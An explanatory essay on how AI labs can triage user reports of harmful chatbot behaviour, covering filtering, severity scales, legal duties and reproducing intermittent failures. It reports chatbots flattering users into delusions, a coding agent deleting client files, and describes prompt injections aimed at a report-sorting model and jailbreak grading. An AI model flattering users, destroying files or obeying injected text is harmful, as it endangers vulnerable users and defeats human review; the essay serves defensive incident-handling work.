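Staff can save time by reading one report from each group of similar ones. Software usually groups them by converting each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding lists that are close together. Bug bounties have long discouraged duplicates by paying only the first person to report a fault, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes. That rule has less effect now that many people can run the same AI tool on the same code. Stenberg has noticed detailed duplicates that he thinks people could not have written independently.

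Matching also depends on good records. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that developers fix many faults without any public report. A language model can present one of these old fixes as a new discovery, and there may be no record showing that it isn't new. A lab that quietly corrects a behaviour creates the same problem for its own reviewers.

Grouping can hide reports that look familiar but differ in an important detail. The nurse's complaint might end up in a large group of mostly English reports about biased answers, a problem the lab believes it has fixed. An engineer may reasonably treat the sister's report as the fortieth account of a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but no one else has reported her brother. The lab can merge such reports for the technical investigation, but someone should still read each one to see whether a person is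 in danger.

### Reputation and rate limits

HackerOne scores reporters on how their earlier reports turned out. Since January 2026, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, has required reporters to have at least 1.0 on one of these scores, Signal, according to CodeNote's *Bug Bounty Programs in Open Source Projects*. This stops banned people from reporting again through new accounts, since a new account has no record.

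It also excludes everyone reporting for the first time. The professional tester might qualify, but the nurse, the sister and probably the developer would not. Most users will report a chatbot only once or twice in their lives, so they will never build up a score.

A reporter's reputation can also bias reviewers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different decisions, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to get the more favourable one. A lab could reasonably move reports from people with good reputations up the queue, but it should hide the reporter's reputation from the person who decides whether the report is valid.

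Rate limits cap how many reports one account can send in a given period. Stenberg wanted to be able to set them at curl, along with a minimum account age. A rate limit would stop someone from using a script to send 500 reports from one account in an afternoon, but it wouldn't stop 500 accounts from sending one report each.

Daily limits would also hinder some of the most useful senders. A limit of five a day would have blocked most of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 20 reports to OpenAI, and the Human Line Project would need seven weeks to submit its 237 responses. Labs could solve this by giving known charities and researchers larger allowances, or by letting senders attach many transcripts to one report. The second option would also suit the tester with 50 transcripts.

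### Required evidence

Evidence is most useful when the recipient can check it without trusting the sender. Google now prefers reports that are "concise, containing only a reproducer", plus the files needed to check and route them, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A reproducer is code or a set of steps that triggers the fault. Stenberg reports that AI tools now often produce good reproducers, so genuine testers can meet this requirement more easily.

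Reviewers can now trust well-presented evidence much less. They used to have some reason to trust a well-written report, because it often reflected careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* notes that inexperienced and malicious senders can now imitate the conventions of such reports, including the error logs. The fake debugger output sent to curl would have satisfied a form that only required an attachment.

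A lab has an advantage over curl because most conversations with its chatbot take place on its own servers. If a user attaches a conversation from within the product, the lab knows it is genuine, however badly the user describes the problem.

Requiring evidence shuts out people without access to the conversation, such as the sister. Others may have deleted a distressing chat or used the model through another company's product. The lab should use evidence to decide where a report goes, not whether to accept it. A report with a working prompt could go straight to automatic testing, and one that describes serious harm without other evidence could go to a person.

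### Sorting with AI

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether language models can tell valid security reports from invalid ones. They collected 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, 1,400 of which reviewers had rejected. They asked GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to act as expert reviewers and label each report in a test set of 1,989. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the remaining reports.

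GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy of 82% sounds respectable, but accepting every report would have scored about 86%, because so few of the published reports were invalid. If the three models performed equally well on the imaginary lab's 10,000 reports, staff would still have thousands to read:

| Filter | Real reports passed, of 100 | Other reports passed, of 9,900 |
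|---|---|---|
| Filter in the opening example | 90 | 495 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | about 7,180 |
| DeepSeek | 85 | about 5,550 |
| RoBERTa, trained on earlier decisions | 96 | about 5,690 |

A lab could probably do better than this today. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and real reports may be harder to tell from bad ones in a published set than in an ordinary inbox, since people have less reason to publish obvious junk. Zheng and colleagues found that the models improved when given a list of typical reasons for rejection, though they tried this on only one type of vulnerability. Still, the filter in the opening example was far better than any they tested, and a lab shouldn't assume its own filter has such low error rates without measuring them.

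The small model's result suggests that past decisions are useful for training, but they also carry a risk for behavioural harm reports. If reviewers have usually closed reports they couldn't reproduce, a model trained on their decisions will learn to reject reports like the sister's. Some of the errors in the study came from reports that relied on screenshots or videos and contained little text, much like hers. The lab should also measure the filter's errors separately for each language, because good overall figures could hide the loss of nearly every report in Romanian.

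The sender's account of what might happen can also easily inflate a language model's severity score. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score the severity of the faults in 240 bug bounty reports. With every wording of the request, the models scored at least 45% of the reports higher than the vendor and reporter had agreed. In one report, a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A more recent model added a full takeover of the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave the fault 6.1 out of 10. When the researchers separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims, the model's score fell to 4.2, closer to the one in the US government's vulnerability database.

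They tried this restructuring on only four reports, and it didn't settle every disagreement. But a lab could add separate boxes for "What happened?" and "What are you worried could happen?" to its report form with very little effort.

For now, a language model seems better suited to preparing reports than to closing them. It can translate the nurse's conversation, suggest which team should see it, and find similar cases. If the lab lets the model close reports, staff should read a sample of the closed ones.

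### Coordinated and manipulative reports

Some people send reports to change a model's behaviour for their own ends. Suppose 500 accounts complain within a day, in similar words, that a chatbot's answer about a vaccine is offensive. They could be opponents of vaccination who want the model to stop answering, or they could equally be members of a patients' group that asked everyone to write in about a real insult. Treating the reports as votes would let the opponents control the model, but discarding every coordinated complaint would silence the patients.

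Similar wording, new accounts and a sudden burst of reports can show that people are acting together, but not whether they are right. To check, the lab can group 500 such reports as one claim and ask the model the reported question several hundred times in new conversations. A campaign can't easily change how often the model gives an offensive answer in this test.

A single user can also stage a failure by telling the chatbot to play a bigot and then reporting only the insult it produces. The full transcript would show the instruction, provided it included any custom settings and saved memory. The model may still have been wrong to comply, but that is a different failure from insulting a user who asked an ordinary question.

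People who exaggerate are harder to deal with, because many of them are sincere. Feng and colleagues' findings suggest that a sender could move up an automated queue by describing a catastrophe the fault might cause. This would disadvantage people like the nurse, who describe only what they saw.

A report can also contain a prompt injection meant to make the AI that sorts reports mark it as urgent or reveal other users' reports. The lab can't reject every report containing such text, because a genuine report of a jailbreak has to include the prompt. Instead, it should limit what the sorting model can do. A model that can only choose a category and a queue could still misfile a report, but it couldn't leak other reports or change anything outside the queue.

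### Letters about extraordinary discoveries

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

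An ordinary filter would probably have discarded these emails, though they were early evidence that ChatGPT was encouraging people to believe such claims about the universe. The emails described no fault, the senders were delighted with the product, and anyone who checked the claims would presumably have found them false or impossible to test.

OpenAI had noticed the warning but wasn't well equipped to follow it up. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. On 25 April it released its excessively flattering update. Users had preferred the update in tests, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to validate them. Users complained at once, and within days OpenAI restored the late-March version. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been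 too flattering.

In August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows how many of these crises a faster response would have prevented.

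The emails also got attention because they reached the chief executive. Allan Brooks, who wrote to the support team, got increasingly generic replies. A lab can't depend on users knowing whom to email, or on an executive reading a strange email in full.

Reviewers should judge separately whether a letter's claims are true and whether it suggests that the model behaved badly. They can usually make the second judgement without settling the first. If a user wrote to announce his new theory of physics, it would be enough to see that a chatbot had called the theory a breakthrough and had claimed to be conscious and to have chosen him. The reviewer wouldn't need to find the error in the theory.

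Some users may write to the lab because its chatbot suggested it. ChatGPT urged a recruiter in Toronto to warn national security agencies after telling him that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

A letter alone doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the belief. People sent grand theories to universities and companies long before chatbots existed, and some senders may be joking or writing fiction. With the sender's permission, a reviewer could read the conversation to see who first suggested the idea and whether the model encouraged the person to check it with anyone else.

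These letters matter because someone like the brother, who sees nothing wrong, probably wouldn't press a "Report a problem" button but might well write to share his discovery. A lab could set its filter to keep any message whose sender believes that the chatbot is conscious, has chosen them or has revealed a great truth, even if the sender files it as praise. If 1% of the 9,415 discarded messages in the opening example were like this, one person could read all 94 in a day.

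## Judging severity and acting on urgent reports

Once a report passes the filter, someone has to decide how soon to act on it, based on severity, urgency and confidence. A single "priority" field tends to merge the three. Severity is how bad the harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can undo it. Urgency is whether someone is in danger now. Confidence is how likely the report is to be true.

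The developer whose agent deleted client files has suffered a serious loss and has the log to prove it, but the damage is done, and an answer tomorrow is nearly as useful as one tonight. The sister has almost no proof that a chatbot is feeding her brother's delusion, but he will probably talk to it again this evening. If a lab multiplied the three ratings into one score, her lack of proof would lower her score even if the other two ratings were high, and her report would wait behind the developer's.

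### A first look before any proof

A lab should act on a report of someone in danger before trying to reproduce the fault, even though engineers normally want to reproduce a fault first. Reproduction can take days, and in the sister's case it may be impossible.

A quick look by a person costs much less. If only one in 20 reports of someone in danger is true and a first look takes 15 minutes, the lab would spend five hours of staff time for each real case it found. If the 10,000 daily reports in the earlier example included 100 of this kind, checking them would take 25 hours of staff time a day. Two people on duty at all hours could handle that, and the lab would need to employ eight or nine people to cover the shifts.

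In those 15 minutes the reviewer would read the whole report, check for earlier flags or complaints about the same account, and save the relevant records before they are routinely deleted. The reviewer would also ask the sender the most important questions, which in the sister's case are whether her brother has talked about dying or hurting anyone, and whether he is eating and sleeping. If he has talked about dying, she should call the emergency services at once, since she knows where he is and the lab may not.

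Anything the lab does to the account at this stage should be easy to reverse, because some of these reports will be false and a few will be malicious. An abusive former partner could describe a victim as delusional to get her account suspended. The reviewer should therefore tell the sender nothing about the account's contents. A ban could also backfire with someone like the brother, who might take it as proof that powerful people want to suppress his theory. A milder first step would be to turn off the chatbot's memory and switch him to a model that challenges such claims more firmly.

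### Jane Doe's report to OpenAI

A San Francisco lawsuit describes what can happen when a report doesn't get a proper first review. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. She says the chatbot also wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports about her supposed psychological faults, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. When she filed these allegations, she had not seen his chat logs and relied largely on emails he had sent or copied to her.

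According to Doe, an automated system flagged the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025. OpenAI deactivated the account on the 28th and rejected his appeal the same day, saying it had reviewed the account carefully. The next day, after a member of the safety team looked at the account, OpenAI restored it and apologised. He then sent the Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports about Doe, which gave her full name. The team replied with advice on logging in.

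In the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, the lawyer Nathan Mubasher says the decision to restore the account will be harder to defend than anything the AI did. But the reviewer may have had a reason for it. Doe cites a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of danger. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. Writing of that kind might well set off a weapons filter, and a reviewer who found no weapon could reasonably have lifted the ban. If so, the reviewer was right to dismiss the flag, but nobody checked whether the man was dangerous in some other way.

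Another title, "Violence list expansion", is harder to explain innocently. Doe saw both titles in a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, about four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so it isn't clear that the reviewer could have seen either conversation.

On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI's safety and support addresses. She named the man, gave his email address and called him her stalker. She said that ChatGPT let him produce large numbers of false reports about her and was making his delusions worse, and she asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day she received a reply from the support address, signed only with a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it. Doe says she heard nothing more.

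Two days after her notice, he left her a strange, accusing voicemail. On 31 December he left another, in which he threatened her legs. She alleges that he also used ChatGPT that day to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

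OpenAI says it suspended his account that same day, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the November reply Doe quotes, unless "the situation" means his release. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that OpenAI was reviewing her filing and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The quoted statement didn't address her claim that OpenAI had ignored her.

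On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy shares some of that concern about a court order, but points out that the objection wouldn't apply if OpenAI chose to cut off the user. A lab is therefore freer to act than a court, and can act sooner. Doe's lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the man had already contacted her again by the time of the order.

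Paul Hebert, who runs a support group for people dependent on AI, also says that OpenAI failed to act on warnings. He sued the company in May 2026 and alleges that it did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, Tech Observer reports.

### Rules for escalation

If Doe's claims are accurate, OpenAI replied to her within about a day, so it would have met a target for reply times. A lab should measure how long it takes someone with the power to restrict the reported account to make a decision.

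Her message also fell between two categories. It was a complaint about another user's conduct and a complaint about what the model was writing, and it reached a support desk that may have had authority over neither. A few rules would make this kind of failure less likely:

- Anyone who reads incoming messages, including support staff, can send one to the urgent queue without having to prove it.
- The reviewer of an urgent report sees every earlier flag, ban, appeal and complaint about the account.
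- One named person remains responsible for the report until the lab has made a decision.
- Nobody can lower a report's urgency alone. A second person has to agree, and they record their reason.

Doe has asked the court for something like the last of these rules. She wants OpenAI to stop reversing safety flags without a documented review. Under the second rule, whoever opened her notice would have seen the August ban and the email linking to a report about her.

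These rules would produce some false alarms, and they would need a limit on how often the lab contacts the police. By the earlier estimate, about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI referred even 1% of them, police forces would receive 18,000 referrals a week, many about people who had only wanted to talk. The lab should probably reserve police referrals for cases with a specific threat, an identifiable person at risk and some sign that the danger is imminent. Doe's case arguably met that standard by the end of December, though in November she had not yet reported a threat of violence.

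### How security teams score severity

Urgency determines how soon someone looks at a report. Severity matters more afterwards, when the lab decides how much effort to put into a fix. Security teams usually score severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

One part of the basic score covers whether someone can carry out the attack over the internet, how difficult it is, whether it needs a login and whether a victim has to do anything. The other part covers the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a fault that lets any stranger on the internet read, change and shut down everything on a machine scores 9.8. The CVSS user guide warns that the score measures severity, not risk, so a team has to decide separately what to fix first.

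If an attack does no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the basic score is 0, however easy the attack is. The nurse's report of a demeaning remark about Roma parents and the sister's report would both score 0. The developer's lost files count as damage, but the questions about the attack don't apply because nobody attacked. Version 4.0 added a field for physical injury, but it doesn't change the basic score and wouldn't cover a man who has stopped going to work.

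### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It has five levels, from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
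|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unreliable output that an expert has to sort through |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability (score 0) |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The attacker needs to be skilled at using language models |
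| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (score 0) |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and classifies the jailbreak as informational. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself (such as a new critical weakness in widely used software), a flaw that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

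Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a weakness in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. If someone got a model to do the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The scale mixes severity with urgency, because its first two axes measure what an attacker gains and its last two measure how quickly the jailbreak could become a problem. The professional tester's prompt would score 0 for discoverability while it was secret and the maximum once it was posted on a public forum, even though it would be no more powerful. A lab using the scale would need to rescore a jailbreak whenever it became more widely known.

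The floor stops anyone from downgrading an inconvenient finding, but it also stops them from correcting a score that the formula set too high. That seems acceptable for jailbreak reports, which arrive in modest numbers from people with some expertise. It would work badly for automated flags on user accounts, where many alarms are false and the lab has to be able to withdraw them. Requiring a second person's agreement is a better safeguard there.

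Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and it would be a mistake to use it for other harms. The chatbot has given the brother no ability to attack anyone, so an assessor would score his capability gain as zero, stop at the first axis, and rate the report of his breakdown as informational.

### Axes for harm to the user

There is less to borrow for ordinary harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries, but it is about institutions and leaves out the operational details of reporting. The scale below is an original proposal, and nobody has tested it. It has four axes:

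| Axis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The person is annoyed | The person dies |
| Permanence | A correction or refund repairs the harm | Nobody can undo it |
| Reach | The behaviour needs rare circumstances | Many people, or most of a particular group, could meet it |
| Awareness | The person sees the problem and can stop | The person can't recognise it |

The depth of the harm would set the minimum level: 0 for annoyance, 1 for distress or a small loss, 2 for the loss of work, savings or close relationships, 3 for serious illness or injury, and 4 for death. One or more high ratings on the other axes would raise the level by only one, because otherwise a developer's permanently lost files could reach the same level as a death. If nobody has been hurt yet, the assessor would rate the worst outcome that could realistically follow.

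The list includes awareness because it affects how long the harm lasts. The nurse saw at once that the remark was offensive and could close the app. The brother sees nothing wrong, so he has no reason to stop.

Assessors should judge reach by how many people could encounter the behaviour, since the number of complaints partly reflects who is inclined to complain. For small groups, they should consider the share of the group affected. Otherwise a remark that insults most Roma users would always rank below a minor annoyance for English speakers.

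The lab should also record whether the model went along with a harmful idea, encouraged it or suggested it first. This helps engineers decide what to change, but it shouldn't affect the severity score because it doesn't make the person's injury any less serious.

Two assessors could easily disagree about how severe a case is. Morrin and colleagues' trained raters often disagreed even on whether an account described a delusion, which is a simpler judgement. Before relying on the scale, a lab should have several people score the same old reports independently and rewrite any level on which they often differ.

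### What authorities ask for

In December 2025, 42 US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked each company to:

- publish a timeline for responding to incidents, with 24 hours for high-risk outputs as an example
- count complaints about sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and publish the totals
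- tell users directly if they may have been exposed to harmful outputs of this kind
- provide clear complaint channels, with an anonymous option, and test that they work
- publish a protocol on whether and when it will alert police, mental health professionals or parents

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains that such letters have no legal force, but they make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody warned it. The attorneys general of California and Texas did not sign the letter.

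Georgetown Law (2025) had already published the 24-hour example, in almost the same words, in a list in November. Neither the list nor the letter specifies what counts as a response. The letter also defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, which would include an invented football score, and it doesn't define "high-risk". A lab that adopted the deadline would have to decide which outputs the deadline covered. The request to test complaint channels is easier to act on. A lab could send itself a realistic report every week, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate in effect did to OpenAI, and check whether it reached the right person.

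The European Union has more detailed rules. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a code of practice (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out how. The code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way of showing compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

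Companies that sign the code agree to tell users how to report incidents. The companies' deadline for sending an initial report to the authorities depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

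Harm to health explicitly includes mental health, so the brother's case could qualify. A company also has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, and the initial report doesn't need to analyse the cause. The company therefore can't wait until it has reproduced the behaviour. But the 15-day deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If nobody reads the sister's message, the company could argue that the 15 days never started. Regulators could prevent this by counting from the day the report arrived.

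Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring or medicine but usually not ordinary chatbots. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect a later investigation. Many of the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A similar precaution is still sensible for chatbots. A lab that changes a model within hours of a complaint should first save the old version and settings, so that it's still possible to find out what went wrong.

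California, New York and China have their own laws:

| Rule | What it covers | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
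| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similarly extreme kind | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Complaints from the public | Each provider sets and publishes its own | In force since August 2023 |

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. None of the four sample reports would count as one, because nobody has died or been physically injured and nothing suggests a catastrophe. The Chinese measures are the only ones in the table that deal directly with ordinary complaints. They require providers to offer a convenient channel, publish how they handle complaints and how long that takes, and tell people the result, so a similar rule would entitle the nurse to an answer.

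### Response times for the four reports

The table applies the proposed severity scale to the four reports. The response times are also proposals.

| Report | Severity | Urgency | Confidence | First look by a person | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 3 | High, since he talks to the chatbot most nights | Low | Within an hour | Within 24 hours |
| Developer | 3 | Medium, since the agent could delete more files | High | Within one working day | Within three working days |
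| Nurse | 2 | Low | Medium | Within three working days | Within two weeks |
| Tester | 1 to 4, depending on the subject | Low while the prompt is secret | High | Within one working day | Within a week |

The brother has stopped going to work and no longer answers his friends, so his sister's report has a severity of at least 2. His lack of awareness raises it to 3. The developer's report also starts at 2, for lost files and income, and rises to 3 because other users have described similar failures and the files may be gone for good. The two reports have the same severity but very different deadlines. A one-hour deadline is realistic for the sister's report because 100 urgent reports a day is about four an hour, and two reviewers who each spend 15 minutes per report can handle eight an hour.

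In the sister's case, the lab has 24 hours to decide whether to change how the chatbot responds to her brother, and whether to open his conversations without his permission. The case for opening them is strongest if she says he has talked about dying. If she says he is eating, sleeping and speaking to her, the lab could change the chatbot's behaviour on his account without anyone reading his conversations.

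Before anyone reads the log, an automatic reply should tell the developer to stop using the disk until someone has tried to recover the data, because new files can overwrite deleted ones. The lab should then decide within three days whether to make the agent ask permission before deleting anything. It can make that decision without knowing how often the fault occurs.

The remark the nurse reported caused distress, which is level 1, but it could reach many Roma users, which raises it to level 2. Her report can safely wait a few days. The lab should handle it sooner if it learns that a clinic is using the chatbot to write to patients, since the remarks could then reach families who never chose to use it.

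The severity of the tester's report depends on what the 50 requests were about. Detailed help with a biological weapon would be level 4, and a set of crude jokes would be level 1. Its urgency depends on who else has the prompt. If the prompt appears on a public forum on a Saturday night, the lab needs someone on duty who can block it before Monday.

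## Reproducing a behaviour that occurs only some of the time

To find the cause of a harmful behaviour, or to check that a later change to the model has worked, engineers have to make the behaviour happen again and count how often it does. This is difficult because the same prompt may produce a demeaning remark one time and a polite answer the next. Engineers still need to do this after taking a precaution, such as making the developer's coding agent ask before it deletes files, because the precaution doesn't explain why the agent deleted the wrong ones.

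### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a person, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of refusing the customer's request. A customer who complains about a refusal is describing something the agent really does, but an engineer who repeats the request once will almost certainly see something else.

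A setting called temperature controls how random the model's output is. In the same example, halving the temperature lowers the chance of a refusal to 0.1%, and doubling it raises the chance to 7.9%. To get repeatable results, engineers sometimes test at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. This agent would never refuse at that setting, so the engineer might close a valid complaint. Testing with the user's settings is safer.

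Even temperature 0 doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on the server's load, changes the order in which the server adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. *GYROval* (2026) reports that this reduces a server's throughput by about a third, and that commercial services don't currently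 guarantee repeatable answers.

Hydari and Iqbal list further sources of variation outside the model. Applied to chatbots and coding agents, the main sources are:

| Source | What can differ | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The next token | Fix the random numbers, or run the prompt many times |
| Servers | Rounding, hardware, the other requests in the group | Use a machine the lab fully controls |
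| Hidden instructions | The product's directions to the model, which users don't see | Restore the version in use that day |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier conversations | Restore the notes |
| Earlier messages | Everything the user and the chatbot have already written | Replay the whole conversation |
| Tools | Files, web pages, databases | Use copies or recorded results |
| Model updates | The model behind an unchanged name | Keep old versions |

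Rewording a prompt can also change the answer, so an engineer who retypes the nurse's question from her description is running a different test from one who uses her exact words. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were distinct when researchers repeated a prompt exactly at temperature 0, and 57% when they reworded it. That is a small, old model, and two differently worded answers may be equally harmless.

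### From the log to a controlled test

The lab's first step is to retrieve the record of what happened. For a chatbot, this means the conversation, the hidden instructions, the saved notes, the settings and the model version. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging each tool call and its result, any retries and the results of any safety checks, since the final answer often doesn't show where a run went wrong. The developer's log contains the commands but probably not the hidden instructions, so the lab needs its own copy.

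The lab also has to decide which staff can open these records. When users let Anthropic train on their conversations, the company removes their identity before anyone reviews the conversations, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. That protects users, but it wouldn't help a reviewer find one man's conversations after his sister reported them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes a separate safety version of Clio, its tool for analysing how people use Claude. A few authorised staff can link that version's results to accounts. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an activity feed where business customers can see staff access to their data.

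A lab may also delete the records it needs before it investigates a report. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most powerful class of models for 30 days and logs human access to it, according to a support page quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. If a lab deleted its logs after 30 days, the conversation behind a report that waited five weeks in a queue would be gone. A reasonable compromise would be to save the reported conversation when the report arrives, let only the investigator read it, and log each time they do.

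Next, the engineer keeps the conversation up to the user's last message before the failure and generates the next reply many times. Starting from the beginning would usually waste effort, because the new conversation would soon diverge from the reported one. OpenAI uses a similar method, which it calls *deployment simulation*, before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how the new model receives the opening of a real conversation and generates the next reply.

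Replaying the developer's case takes more work because the engineer has to rebuild the project folder with dummy files, supply the recorded results of the earlier commands, and start the agent just before the deletion. Every run needs a fresh copy of the folder, because any files deleted in one run would be missing from the next.

In a long conversation, the cause may lie many messages before the reply that someone complained about. Engineers can look for it by rewriting one earlier message and continuing from there. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did this with 482 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They found the first seriously concerning reply in each. Making the user's preceding message calmer made that reply less concerning. Replacing the reply with a safer one improved the chatbot's later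 replies, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. With the brother's permission, an engineer could find the first reply that treated his theory as a discovery, replace it with a more sceptical one and see how the conversation continues.

Finally, the engineer changes one factor at a time. Suppose the nurse's Romanian question about vaccinating a Roma family produces a demeaning remark in 36 of 3,000 new conversations, or 1.2%. The engineer then runs five variations, with these invented results:

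| What the engineer changed | Demeaning remarks in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
| Deleted the saved note that she works as a nurse | 33 |
| Removed the product's hidden instructions | 35 |
| Asked in English | 2 |
| Asked about a Hungarian family instead | 0 |
| Used the previous version of the model | 4 |

A rough test for rare events is that a difference between two counts is unlikely to be chance if it exceeds twice the square root of their sum. For 36 and 33 that threshold is about 17, so the difference of 3 could easily be chance. For 36 and 4 the threshold is about 13, and the difference of 32 is well above it. The fault therefore depends on the language and the group, and it grew much worse with the latest version of the model. An engineer would start by investigating what changed in training between the two versions, not the memory feature.

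Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that only work together. In 2026, an instruction to write shorter answers was one of the changes that made Claude Code worse, and it did so in combination with other changes to the hidden instructions. If no single change makes a difference, the engineer should try pairs of changes.

### How many runs are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, one run avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

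1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

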